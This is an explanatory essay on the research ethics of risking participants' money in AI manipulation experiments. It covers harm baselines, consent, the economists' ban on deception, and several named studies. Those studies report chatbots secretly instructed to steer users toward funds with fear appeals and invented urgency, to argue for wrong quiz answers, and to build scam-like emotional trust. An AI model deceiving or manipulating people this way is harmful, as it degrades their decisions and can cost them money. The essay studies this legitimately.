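# Research ethics of imposing real financial losses in AI manipulation experiments

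## What does it mean for an AI manipulation study to cost people money?

In an AI manipulation experiment, people interact with an AI system that tries to steer their beliefs or choices by bypassing or misleading their reasoning. Researchers run these experiments to find out how far a chatbot can push someone towards a choice that is bad for them, such as a poor investment. Money is a convenient measure because researchers can count how much each participant has at the end.

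Imposing real losses also makes the ethics difficult. A study of harmful influence needs an outcome that is bad for the participant, and the researcher brings it about by writing the AI system's instructions and deciding what the wrong choice will cost. In an ordinary drug trial, some patients may fall ill, but nobody designs the trial to make them ill. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) took the strict view that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible, and measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy. Yet the EU's AI Act, as they point out, prohibits manipulative AI practices only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm", so the legal test depends on the kind of outcome that they think an experimenter may not produce.

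### Manipulation, and two kinds of harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. An AI adviser uses both when it quotes a fund's true past returns and then invents a deadline for buying.

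Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some familiar case. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor a trick, though most people would call it manipulative. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. One of them, Anne Barnhill, suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to name the specific feature of the influence that people object to. That seems the right advice for experimenters, because a report that "the adviser invented a deadline" is easier to judge than a report that "the adviser was manipulative".

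El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from the manipulation itself, which bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning. *Outcome harm* occurs when the person ends up worse off as a result, and it includes economic harm. Either can occur without the other. If an adviser gives an honest and complete account of a risky fund, and the participant invests and loses money when the market falls, the participant suffers outcome harm without being manipulated. If the adviser instead frightens the participant into a fund that then doubles in value, the participant has been manipulated despite gaining money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, few philosophers would say that the gain removes the wrong, although when manipulation does harm its target, that harm plausibly adds to the wrong.

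Manipulation and financial loss can each occur without the other, so an experimenter who wants to show that manipulation costs people money has to measure both the tactics and the losses. Repaying participants afterwards makes up for their losses but does not address the manipulation itself.

### A ladder of financial outcomes

Studies can attach money to a choice in four ways, which range roughly from no cost to the kind of loss a real fraud causes.

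In the lowest-stakes design, the *hypothetical choice*, participants say what they would buy or invest in, but no money changes hands. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design expressly to protect its 233 participants, who discussed imagined purchases or emotional dilemmas with an AI agent. In the purchase scenarios, participants whose agent had a hidden aim switched to a harmful option in about six out of ten cases, compared with roughly a third for those with a neutral agent. The effect on stated preferences was large, but nobody bought anything, so participants could go along with the agent out of politeness or boredom without losing money.

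A *forgone bonus* is extra pay that a participant could have earned or kept but gave up or lost through a choice in the study. The participant still receives the basic fee, so at worst they earn less than they could have.

With a *loss from an endowment*, the researcher gives the participant money at the start and takes any losses from it. This can pay the same amounts as a forgone bonus. A study that hands over $10 and takes back $6 after a bad choice pays the same as one that gives $4 and adds a $6 bonus for a good choice, but in the endowment version the participant has already held the money.

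An *out-of-pocket loss* leaves the participant with less money than before the study began. Somebody who arrives with $50 of their own and goes home with $44 has an out-of-pocket loss of $6. Scam victims suffer this kind of loss, and it is the hardest of the four for a researcher to justify.

### The ten-dollar example

Suppose a participant receives $10 at the start of a study, and an AI adviser steers them into a fund that does badly, leaving them with $4. Whether they have suffered a loss depends on the baseline, the situation against which their result is compared. They are $4 richer than when they arrived but $6 poorer than if they had kept the money. A third possible baseline is what participants without an adviser earned. If those participants went home with $9 on average, the advised participant ended up with $5 less.

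| Baseline | Amount under the baseline | Amount the participant has | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the study | $0 | $4 | +$4 |
| Endowment left untouched | $10 | $4 | −$6 |
| Average unadvised participant | $9 | $4 | −$5 |

Measuring from arrival is what Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, calls the temporal account, on which a person is harmed if they are worse off than they were before. Unruh adds that philosophers seldom take it seriously. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, shows why with the case of a doctor who slows the progress of a patient's disease. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped. A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the disease, which is why medical researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones.

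The $10 study has the same problem in reverse. The researcher gives the participant $10, and the adviser then talks them into losing $6. Counting from arrival hides the loss, because the participant still leaves with $4 more than they came with. To isolate the adviser's effect, a researcher has to compare advised participants with people who received the $10 but no advice, so the third row of the table is the scientifically relevant one. If unadvised participants had mostly picked the same bad fund and gone home with an average of $3, the adviser would have left this participant $1 better off than that average, despite the $6 loss. A researcher can use this comparison to estimate what the advice cost on average, but not what it cost one particular person, who might have chosen the fund anyway.

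The ethics of the study is separate from the effect of the adviser. Immerman's own proposal uses doing nothing as the baseline. An action harms a person if they would have fared better had the one acting left them alone. If the adviser is the one acting, doing nothing means giving no advice, so the advice did harm, leaving the participant with $4 instead of perhaps $9. But if the researcher is the one acting, doing nothing means not running the study, and the participant would never have had the $10 to lose. A research team can therefore report that its AI system cost people money and also maintain that its study left nobody worse off, because the two claims use different baselines. This is also how Akbulut and colleagues can describe their experiment as having real incentives but no real-world harm.

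That defence is open to an objection about entitlement. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an event as harming a person if it leaves them worse off than some default level and caused that outcome rather than a better one. With dollars standing in for well-being, the first condition in the example is 4 < *d*, where *d* is the default. The participant has suffered no harm if *d* is 0, but has if *d* is 10 and the advice caused the loss. The answer therefore depends on *d*, and the paper offers no general method for choosing it. It illustrates the difficulty with two cases that have the same structure. A man who thinks about giving a friend some golf clubs and then keeps them has not harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect them. But a diner in the United States who decides not to tip arguably has harmed the waiter, whose income depends on tips.

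An endowment can resemble either case. If the $10 comes as a surprise halfway through the session, it is like the golf clubs. If the recruitment notice promised $10 for an hour's work, it is much more like the tip, and a participant who leaves with $4 has worked an hour for $4. The same distinction applies to a forgone bonus. The expectations the researcher created probably matter more than which of the two labels the study uses.

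There is no such dispute about the participant who brought $50 and left with $44, who is poorer even by the measure most favourable to the researcher. That participant may also have behaved differently from one given money by the study, because people tend to take more risk with money they have just received than with their own (the house-money effect).

### What researchers owe participants

An ethics board usually has to approve a study on people before it starts. In the United States, this board is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The three principles behind American practice come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*.

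*Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. Its main application is informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Participants must be told what the study involves and its risks, understand what they are told, and agree without coercion or undue influence. An excessive reward can be an undue influence, which limits how far researchers can raise the stakes by giving participants larger endowments.

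Participants in a manipulation study have to agree to the risk of losing money before the AI system starts talking to them. Their later choice of a fund doesn't show that they accepted the loss, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and if the experiment worked, manipulation produced that choice.

*Beneficence* means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The commission named economic harm among the risks to consider. It observed that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. It also allowed that the interests of others can sometimes justify a risk to participants, as long as the participants' rights are protected. The Belmont Report is therefore less absolute than Akbulut and colleagues, who cite it for their view that real harm is indefensible. On this reading,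 beneficence alone does not forbid a small, disclosed financial loss, but the loss must be weighed against the possible benefits.

*Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research. The commission warned against selecting people for their "manipulability" when the problem under study gives no reason to. A study of who falls for AI manipulation arguably has such a reason, but that does not make it fair to recruit the people whom a loss would hurt most. In Sabour and colleagues' study, unemployed participants appeared to make more harmful financial choices than those in full-time work, although the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also excluded people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress. This is a sensible protection, but the results may not apply to some of the people whom a manipulative system would affect most.

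*Deception* means giving participants false information about the study. Researchers disagree about whether withholding information also counts. *Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what was hidden or false, and why. Payment is *incentive-compatible* when it depends on participants' choices in a way that makes choosing what they truly prefer their best option. In the $10 example, the fund's result must therefore determine how much the participant takes home.

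A manipulation study can rarely disclose everything, because participants who know that the adviser is working against them will treat its advice differently. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure only when the research truly needs it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal (roughly, no greater than those of daily life), and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully. A researcher can therefore conceal the chance of a financial loss only if the loss is small. A larger loss must be disclosed, which puts participants on their guard.

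Researchers in this field want participants' choices to have real consequences, and they want to be honest with participants and leave them with no lasting harm. Any two of these goals are fairly easy to combine. Hypothetical choices are honest and harmless but have no real consequences. Telling people that their money is at stake and then paying everyone in full protects participants and makes the choice feel real, but it requires lying to them. Warning people truthfully that they may lose their own money, and then letting them lose it, is honest and has real consequences but leaves them with the loss. Researchers try to meet all three goals by giving participants an endowment and taking losses from it. This works only to the extent that what participants had when they arrived is a fair baseline for judging harm, and that they treat ten dollars from a researcher as they would treat ten dollars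 of their own.

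## How have AI manipulation studies put participants' money at risk?

Participants in these studies had less money at risk than the stated sums suggest. One experiment asked people to invest an imaginary $1,000, and the most anyone could actually lose was 50 cents of a bonus. Another offered £97 to divide with a charity, but only to people who won a lottery. None of the studies described here took money that participants had brought with them, so none imposed an out-of-pocket loss, the most serious kind.

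### Imaginary portfolios

Like Sabour and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants an imaginary choice, but only in the first stage of their finance experiment, which had 3,309 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They told participants that they were testing an AI-driven investment platform, and asked them to divide an imaginary $1,000 (or £1,000, or ₹100,000) between two funds the researchers had invented, aiming for the most profit over five years. In the American and British version, the steady fund might gain around 8% in a good year and lose around 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more.

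About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one of the funds. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which had instructions to promote one of the funds without revealing that aim. For roughly half of these participants, its instructions also included using particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. For the other half, its instructions prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. Everyone then divided the $1,000 again.

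Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% of those who read the cards moved most of their imaginary money to the promoted one. So did 65% of those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions and 62% of those who talked to the model without them. Talking to the model moved many more people than reading the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate added little or nothing, and the gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Much of the movement may have come from ordinary persuasion or from talking the decision through.

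It is also hard to say that anyone who switched made a mistake. The model promoted the steady fund to some participants and the risky fund to others, and a reasonable person saving for five years could choose either. Sabour and colleagues, by contrast, decided before their study which options were harmful. The finance results show that an AI system can change people's choices, but not that the new choices were worse.

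### A harmless request in place of an investment

The romance-baiting scam is the fraud that most resembles a long AI conversation. A scammer spends weeks building emotional trust by text message, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an AI system could build this trust as well as a human, but the experiment had to end in something other than theft.

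Twenty-two participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI system. The partners asked participants to do something harmless with an app instead of asking for an investment, as a real scammer would have. Participants complied with the AI system's request 46% of the time and with the human operators' request 18% of the time. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI partner.

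With so few participants, those percentages amount to about ten people who complied with the AI system and four who complied with the humans. The gap would have disappeared if three fewer people had complied with the AI system and three more with the humans. The result is still striking because each participant dealt with both kinds of partner, so it can't be explained by one group happening to be more trusting.

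The request in the experiment was a small favour involving an app, and many people who would do that for a new friend would refuse to send that friend their savings. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, whose accounts suggest that gaining a victim's trust and getting them to pay are separate steps. Low-level workers build the relationship, then hand the victim over to senior staff who specialise in extracting money. Victims first make small investments that appear to succeed, and can often withdraw some of the gains, before scammers press them to invest larger sums. The experiment ended before the payment stage, so it is good evidence that an AI system can win the kind of trust that scammers exploit, but the 46% figure should not be read as the share of people who would have lost money.

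This design did make the influence far more realistic than in the other studies here. Participants had a week to form an attachment and no reason to suspect that they were talking to a machine. Most of the other experiments tried to influence participants in a single short session with an adviser they had just met.

### A dollar to invest

The second stage of the finance experiment used money that participants believed was real. After participants chose a final division of the imaginary $1,000, Akbulut and colleagues told them they would receive an extra $1 in addition to a guaranteed $1 bonus. They could keep the extra dollar or stake some or all of it on the strategy they had just chosen. The researchers said that a "Historical Market Replay", supposedly a rerun of past market data, would determine what happened to any money they staked, and used a short quiz to check that participants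 understood the possible payouts.

| Return in the replay | The staked dollar becomes | Total bonus | Compared with keeping the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 5% | $2.00 | $3.00 | +$1.00 |
| Between −5% and +5% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| Loss of more than 5% | $0.50 | $1.50 | −$0.50 |

A participant could therefore lose at most 50 cents, and anyone who lost that much would still have left with a $1.50 bonus. On the ladder, this is a loss from an endowment.

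Whether staking was a bad choice depends on the odds, which Akbulut and colleagues do not state. Let *g* be the chance of a gain of more than 5% and *d* the chance of a loss of more than 5%. The expected change from staking the whole dollar is then

*g* × $1.00 − *d* × $0.50.

Staking loses money on average only if a bad result is more than twice as likely as a good one, and nothing participants read about the funds suggested such odds. If the three results are equally likely, staking earns about 17 cents on average. If the replay is equally likely to double or halve the stake, staking earns an average of 25 cents.

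The case for staking is even stronger for cautious investors. Suppose a participant had put everything into the steady fund, believed its description, and assumed that the replay covered a single year. An 8% gain in a good year would double the staked dollar. A 2% loss in a bad year would fall in the middle band and return the dollar, so the participant would see no risk in staking. By the same arithmetic, a participant could have put up to about 13% of the portfolio in the risky fund without losing more than 5% overall if both funds had a bad year.

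Some participants might still reasonably refuse the coin toss because they would mind losing 50 cents as much as they would enjoy winning a dollar. But under most plausible assumptions about the odds, staking the money was the better financial choice.

In the group whose model had manipulative instructions, 62% staked at least some of the extra dollar, compared with 60% of the other AI group and 52% of the group that read cards. Both AI groups differed significantly from the card readers. In a literal sense, AI manipulation led people to risk their money, but if the replay had been real and the odds at all favourable, the people who talked to the AI system would probably have gone home with slightly more than the others.

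Even in the worst case, the amounts are tiny. About ten more participants per hundred staked money under the manipulative instructions. If each of those ten had staked the full dollar, the average loss across all participants would have been 5 cents if every stake lost half its value, and the average gain would have been 10 cents if every stake doubled.

The staking decision is more useful as a check on sincerity, because participants had little reason to stake a dollar they thought was theirs just to please the chatbot. The rise in staking suggests that the AI system made people more confident in their strategies, whichever fund they had chosen. To test whether it could talk them into a loss, the researchers would have needed a clearly worse option, such as a fund that paid less than the other in every kind of market.

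No replay took place, as participants learned at the end from a debriefing that included a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. Akbulut and colleagues do not report what they paid the people who had staked their dollar, so the real loss could have been anything from nothing to 50 cents. If everyone received at least the full $2, participants lost no money but believed they had until the debriefing.

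The Indian version described the stakes inconsistently. Participants were offered an extra ₹60 and warned that they could lose "part or all" of it, but the payout table in the instructions listed ₹30 as the lowest value of the stake. The paper's main text gives the extra sum as ₹180, which is the largest total payout in the instructions. An Indian participant who read only the warning would have thought they were risking the whole amount, while an American was risking half. This may partly explain differences between countries in how many people staked the money.

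### Donations and supplements

The same research team ran two other experiments in which participants could give up part of a bonus. In the public policy experiment, 3,603 people read or talked about a political question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. They could then donate some or all of a guaranteed bonus of $3 (£3 in the United Kingdom, ₹180 in India) to a non-profit that campaigned for the side they had ended up on. The non-profits did not exist, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window during the study so that nobody could look up the non-profits.

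A donation is a more certain loss than an investment stake. The donor gives up as much as $3, six times the largest possible investment loss, with no chance of a return. But people often give to causes they believe in without being harmed, and 12% of the participants who read cards donated too. A donation counts as harm by the AI system only if the system produced the belief behind it by improper means. Just under 15% of participants in each AI group donated, and the difference from the card readers was small enough to be due to chance.

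In the health experiment, 3,189 people compared two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, and could then trade part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. Giving up 20% of the bonus bought a three-day supply, and each further 20% bought one more day. This is closer to an ordinary bad purchase, since the product didn't exist and the price per day rose steeply after the first three days. About one in ten participants gave up some money, both among those who had talked to an AI system and among those who had read the cards.

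The AI system clearly affected only one of the three kinds of payment, the one where giving up the money was probably sensible. That could be a coincidence, because the experiments also differed in topic and in how persuasive the cards were. Either way, this study of 10,101 participants offers little evidence that AI manipulation made people poorer.

In Google DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes the finance tasks as "simulated investment scenarios" and adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She also writes that the company is exploring how to study higher-stakes situations ethically. Her example, conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, would raise the emotional stakes but not the financial ones.

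### Prizes for correct answers

In a quiz, researchers don't have to decide which choice is bad, because each answer is either right or wrong. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Some acted as persuaders, and the others took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering general knowledge and forecasts of events two weeks ahead. Most quiz takers chatted online with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

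The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Participants in the finance experiment received less of a warning. The researchers introduced the AI system to them as part of an investment platform.

Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the AI system argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with 78.0% accuracy when they told the truth and 62.4% when they misled.

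Bad advice could cost a quiz taker at most a £10 prize that they would otherwise have won. Every participant received £5 for about half an hour's work. The researchers also paid £10 prizes to the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those with a partner and the 25 most accurate among those who worked alone, rather than a bonus for each correct answer. The 50 most successful human persuaders also received £10 each.

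Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that deceptive persuasion lowered quiz takers' earnings. It must sometimes have lowered an individual's earnings, but it can't have lowered those of the persuaded quiz takers as a group, because they shared 50 prizes worth £500 in total whatever their scores. If a wrong answer cost one of them a prize, another member of the group won it. The prize money averaged about 71p each across the roughly 700 people in that group, and the average would have been the same even if the persuaders had misled everybody on every question.

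If the researchers had instead spread the same £500 evenly over all the group's correct answers, each would have earned about 10p, a rate that converts the drop in accuracy into money.

| Help received on all ten questions | Correct answers out of ten | Earnings at 10p each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 70p |
| AI arguing for the right answer | 8.2 | 82p |
| AI arguing for the wrong answer | 5.5 | 55p |
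| AI arguing each way on half the questions | 6.9 | 69p |

An AI system that misled people throughout would have cost them about 15p each. In the actual design, it misled them only about half the time, and the honest half almost made up for the loss. People scored 82.4% when the AI was honest and 55.1% when it misled them, an average of just under 68.8%, compared with 70.2% for people working alone. With human persuaders, the scores were 78.0% and 62.4%, which average 70.2%, so the two effects cancelled exactly.

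Mixing honest and deceptive persuasion in this way is a good design because it let the researchers measure how well an AI system misleads people while barely changing the typical participant's score. They gave up very little scientifically, because they could still analyse the deceptive questions separately.

The protection works only on average, though. If each question had an independent 50% chance of being deceptive, about one quiz taker in six faced seven or more deceptive questions. Someone with exactly seven would expect to get 6.3 answers right with an AI partner, compared with 7.0 alone. The drop is small, but only the top scorers won prizes, about one in fourteen of those with a partner, so one or two extra mistakes could easily have cost someone the whole £10. The researchers could have removed this variation by giving everyone exactly five questions of each kind.

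The balance also depends on the AI system, because a model that is better at misleading than at informing makes the same design more costly for participants. In a follow-up experiment added to a revised version of the paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. Compared with working alone, an even mixture of the two would lower accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, or almost half a question in ten.

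Participants may have had more than their bonus at risk. Some of the follow-up questions concerned personal finance, including whether gold had grown an investor's money more than the S&P 500 share index over the past century (it had not). Participants who left with the wrong answer could in principle act on it later with their own savings. In the original experiment, the researchers revealed the correct answers afterwards, except for forecasts such as whether Tesla's share price would rise over the following two weeks, because nobody knew those answers yet. It seems unlikely that anyone traded shares because of a short chat during a quiz, but a bonus scheme would not record or repay their losses if they did.

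### An honest lottery

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let participants decide about a much larger sum and didn't lie to them about it. They entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a real charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception and that their chat partner would be what it appeared to be. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

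People who talked to the chatbot chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those with a human adviser and £30.40 for those without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study doesn't rule out an effect of advice. The figures are compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by as much as £10, about a third of the average, or raised them by about £1.

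The chatbot was given a description of the decision and told to stay on topic. It had no instructions to steer anyone, so this was not an AI manipulation experiment in the sense used here. It mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenging one. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. An adviser that agrees with people gives them little reason to change their donation, so the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence about what a chatbot with a hidden aim could do.

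Participants rated the chatbot as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers and said that its advice had changed their minds more, but their final donations were about the same. From the questionnaire alone, AI advice would have appeared more influential. This is a reason to be cautious about results that rest entirely on what people say, including those from hypothetical purchases.

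The £97 also overstates what was at stake, because participants were deciding what to do with a lottery prize they would probably never receive. Maier and colleagues do not state the odds of winning, but if there was one prize for the roughly 420 people who made a decision, each ticket was worth about 23p. The £4.60 gap between the chatbot group and the group without advice would then be worth about a penny per person. Participants may well have pictured themselves holding £97, which is the point of using a lottery, but anyone who thought mainly about the odds had little reason to deliberate for long.

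If the chatbot did reduce donations, the winner would keep more of the prize and the charity would receive less, so it is unclear who would lose. The usual worry is the reverse, that an AI system will talk people out of their money. A lower donation can't simply count as good or bad for the participant, because someone whose adviser supplied a convenient excuse for keeping the money might later wish they had given more.

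The promise of honesty did not convince everyone. All the participants who talked to the chatbot believed it was one, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human. The others apparently doubted what the researchers had told them, or forgot it. Participants can likewise disbelieve a true statement about their money, in which case even a real prize may not work as an incentive.

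### Who bore the loss

The table below lists the most money a participant in each study could lose through a choice. Where the amounts varied by country, it gives the American figure.

| Study | What was at stake | Largest possible loss | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Imagined purchases | Nothing | Nobody |
| Gressel and colleagues | A harmless request involving an app | No money | Nobody |
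| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | An extra $1, kept or staked | $0.50 | The participant, unless the researchers paid in full |
| Akbulut and colleagues, public policy | A $3 bonus, kept or donated | $3 | The participant, unless the researchers paid in full |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | A bonus, kept or traded for a supplement | The whole bonus | The participant, unless the researchers paid in full |
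| Schoenegger and colleagues | A £10 prize for accuracy | £10 | Quiz takers who missed a prize, which went to others |
| Maier and colleagues | A £97 lottery prize, kept or shared | £97, if the winner gave it all away | The winner or the charity, depending on the split |

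## Why do economists forbid lying to participants when psychologists allow it?

Akbulut and colleagues invented the market replay in their finance experiment, while Maier and colleagues offered a real lottery prize. Both teams needed people to take a decision about money seriously, but they followed different standards. Psychologists generally accept a false story like the market replay if the research needs it and participants learn the truth afterwards, but most economics journals would reject a paper that relied on one.

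### Payment only works if people believe in it

Economists pay participants to give them a known goal. Someone who earns $6 more from one fund than from another has a clear reason to choose the better fund, so a researcher can measure how far an adviser steers them away from it. If the participant doubts that the $6 is real, the researcher can no longer assume they have that reason. As Gneezy recounts in *Experimental methods* (2026), the economist Vernon Smith made this concern part of the new field of experimental economics in the 1970s. He drew on the work of Sidney Siegel, who had warned in 1964 that college students were so used to hoaxes that they might not believe an experimenter's promise to pay them.

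Suppose a bad choice costs $6, but a participant thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the researchers will pay everyone the same amount anyway. The expected cost for that participant is only $4, but if they make the bad choice, the researchers will report that an AI adviser persuaded someone to give up $6. The researchers can't correct the figure without knowing how likely each participant thought equal payment was.

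Participants can also doubt that other people in the experiment exist. The philosopher Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, illustrates this with a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, who has to accept the division. In an ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. With $10 to divide, 75% of people offered at least half in the ultimatum game, but only 21% gave half in the dictator game and nobody gave more. Forsythe and colleagues took this as evidence that a concern for fairness can't fully explain generous offers. But if some people in the dictator game suspected that the stranger didn't exist, they had nobody to be fair to, and the comparison would be weak evidence about fairness. Forsythe and colleagues told their participants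 the truth, but participants could still have been suspicious if other researchers had taught them to doubt what they were told.

Economists treat participants' trust as a resource that all researchers share. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, compare it to air or water that a few polluters can spoil for everyone. A researcher who lies gets benefits such as a cheaper experiment or a quicker publication, while the harm falls on whoever recruits the same people next. Economists call this a moral hazard, and they don't trust individual researchers to weigh their own convenience fairly against the harm to others.

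Psychologists' research practices give economists some grounds for this distrust. The American Psychological Association (APA) tells researchers to use deception only when there is no workable alternative. Even so, Hertwig and Ortmann (2008), in *Deception in Experiments*, found deception in 63 of the 117 studies that a leading social psychology journal published in 2002. In their earlier article, they looked at 106 studies of how people update probabilities given new evidence, and found that 37 used some form of deception, although other researchers had already shown how to study the same topic without it.

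Economists also overestimate how often psychologists deceive participants, at least those who study decision-making. In a small survey, Hertwig and Ortmann asked 40 economists and 26 psychologists, mostly specialists in that area, how often they used deception. The economists reported using it in 1.7% of their experiments on average, and the psychologists in 17%. The economists had guessed 55% for psychologists. Among the psychologists, 60% said they never used deception, and 20% said they used it in at least half of their experiments.

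### How economists enforce the ban

No law or professional code stops an economist from lying to participants, so editors, referees and laboratories enforce the ban. When the journal *Experimental Economics* began in 1998, its editors asked only that authors explain any deception carefully. According to Gneezy, the journal now refuses to consider papers that use deception.

Referees treat deception less uniformly. Hersch cites a survey by the economist Michał Krawczyk in which 60% of respondents had reviewed an economics journal submission that they considered deceptive. Of those, 33% said they would always recommend rejecting such a paper, 52% would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15% said it would make little difference. If an editor picked two of these reviewers at random, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one always recommended rejection. That risk is enough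 to discourage most researchers from using deception, even without a formal rule.

Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, used to joke that he might publish a deceptive paper but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory. The first paper's results may be sound, because a lie can work on participants who have never encountered one. But participants' trust is a shared resource, and the lie damages the next experiment, when the same people come back knowing that the laboratory lies.

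Some laboratories manage this risk without banning deception outright. The University of California, Berkeley, had one list of participants for researchers who followed the no-deception rule and another for those who didn't. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter explain in *To deceive or not to deceive* (2008) that the laboratory occasionally let researchers deceive people from the first list, and then moved those people to the second.

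### What psychologists would lose

Psychologists use deception mainly because some behaviour changes or disappears when people know that researchers are studying it. Few people will give in to group pressure if a researcher has just told them that the experiment tests whether they will. Deception also lets researchers stage situations too rare to wait for, such as a stranger having a seizure in front of witnesses.

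Bonetti, who argued in 1998 that economists should lift their ban, thought deception was useful mainly because it distracts participants, so they behave more naturally and spontaneously. In Hersch's summary, Cook and Yamagishi argued in 2008 that researchers may need deception to study automatic reactions, such as how provocation affects the punishments people hand out. If every discipline adopted the economists' rule, researchers would have to give up some of these questions. Questions about AI manipulation are likely examples, because warning participants about the adviser would put them on guard.

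The APA's rules are meant to limit deception while still allowing research on such questions. Researchers may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest procedure is feasible. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

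Economists reply that honest procedures are feasible more often than psychologists think. In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) point to an experiment on how people respond to particular patterns of giving by others, which Bonetti had presented as impossible without deception. Another economist, Nicholas Bardsley, later ran a version in which he truthfully told participants that some of the situations they would face were fictitious. He showed that, under certain conditions, participants did best by treating every situation as real. Ortmann and Hertwig even conjecture that researchers could test every theory in economics without deception.

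That conjecture may be right, but Bardsley's method would not hide an AI adviser's aim, because truthfully telling people that only some advisers are manipulative would still make them wary. The method is more promising for the financial stakes, since a researcher could truthfully tell participants that only one of several investment decisions will affect their pay, and then carry out that one.

The need to hide an adviser's aim therefore doesn't justify inventing a payment. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiment, about 2,000 people staked some or all of their extra dollar. Even if every stake had doubled, an honest replay at American rates would have cost at most about $2,000 more than returning them all. But it might have left some participants 50 cents worse off than if they had kept the dollar, and the team had ruled out causing real harm. A false replay let the researchers make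 the risk feel real without putting anyone's money at risk.

### Wronging the participant and harming the next researcher

The economists' argument so far is about data quality, but Smith wrote in 2017 that his "real reason" for the rule was that deception is immoral. On this view, a lie wrongs the participant who hears it, whether or not it affects later experiments.

The moral and methodological arguments often lead to different conclusions. Gneezy imagines a researcher who promises to toss a coin and pay $10 for heads, but skips the toss and tells everyone that they won. Nobody loses money, and half the participants are better off than they would have been with a fair toss. Someone who objects only to broken promises about pay would have little to complain about, but the researcher has still been dishonest. The methodological argument depends on whether participants find out. A lie they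 never discover can't damage their trust in the next researcher, though few people would think that concealing it makes it more honest.

The two arguments also conflict over debriefing. Respect for participants seems to require telling them the truth afterwards, but doing so teaches them that researchers lie. In a 1998 experiment that Ortmann and Hertwig describe, Epley and Huff gave participants false feedback on a reading test. They then explained the study to everyone but told only some participants about the deception. Those who learned the truth expected to be more suspicious in future studies. A researcher who cared only about the supply of trusting participants would therefore have a reason not to disclose the deception.

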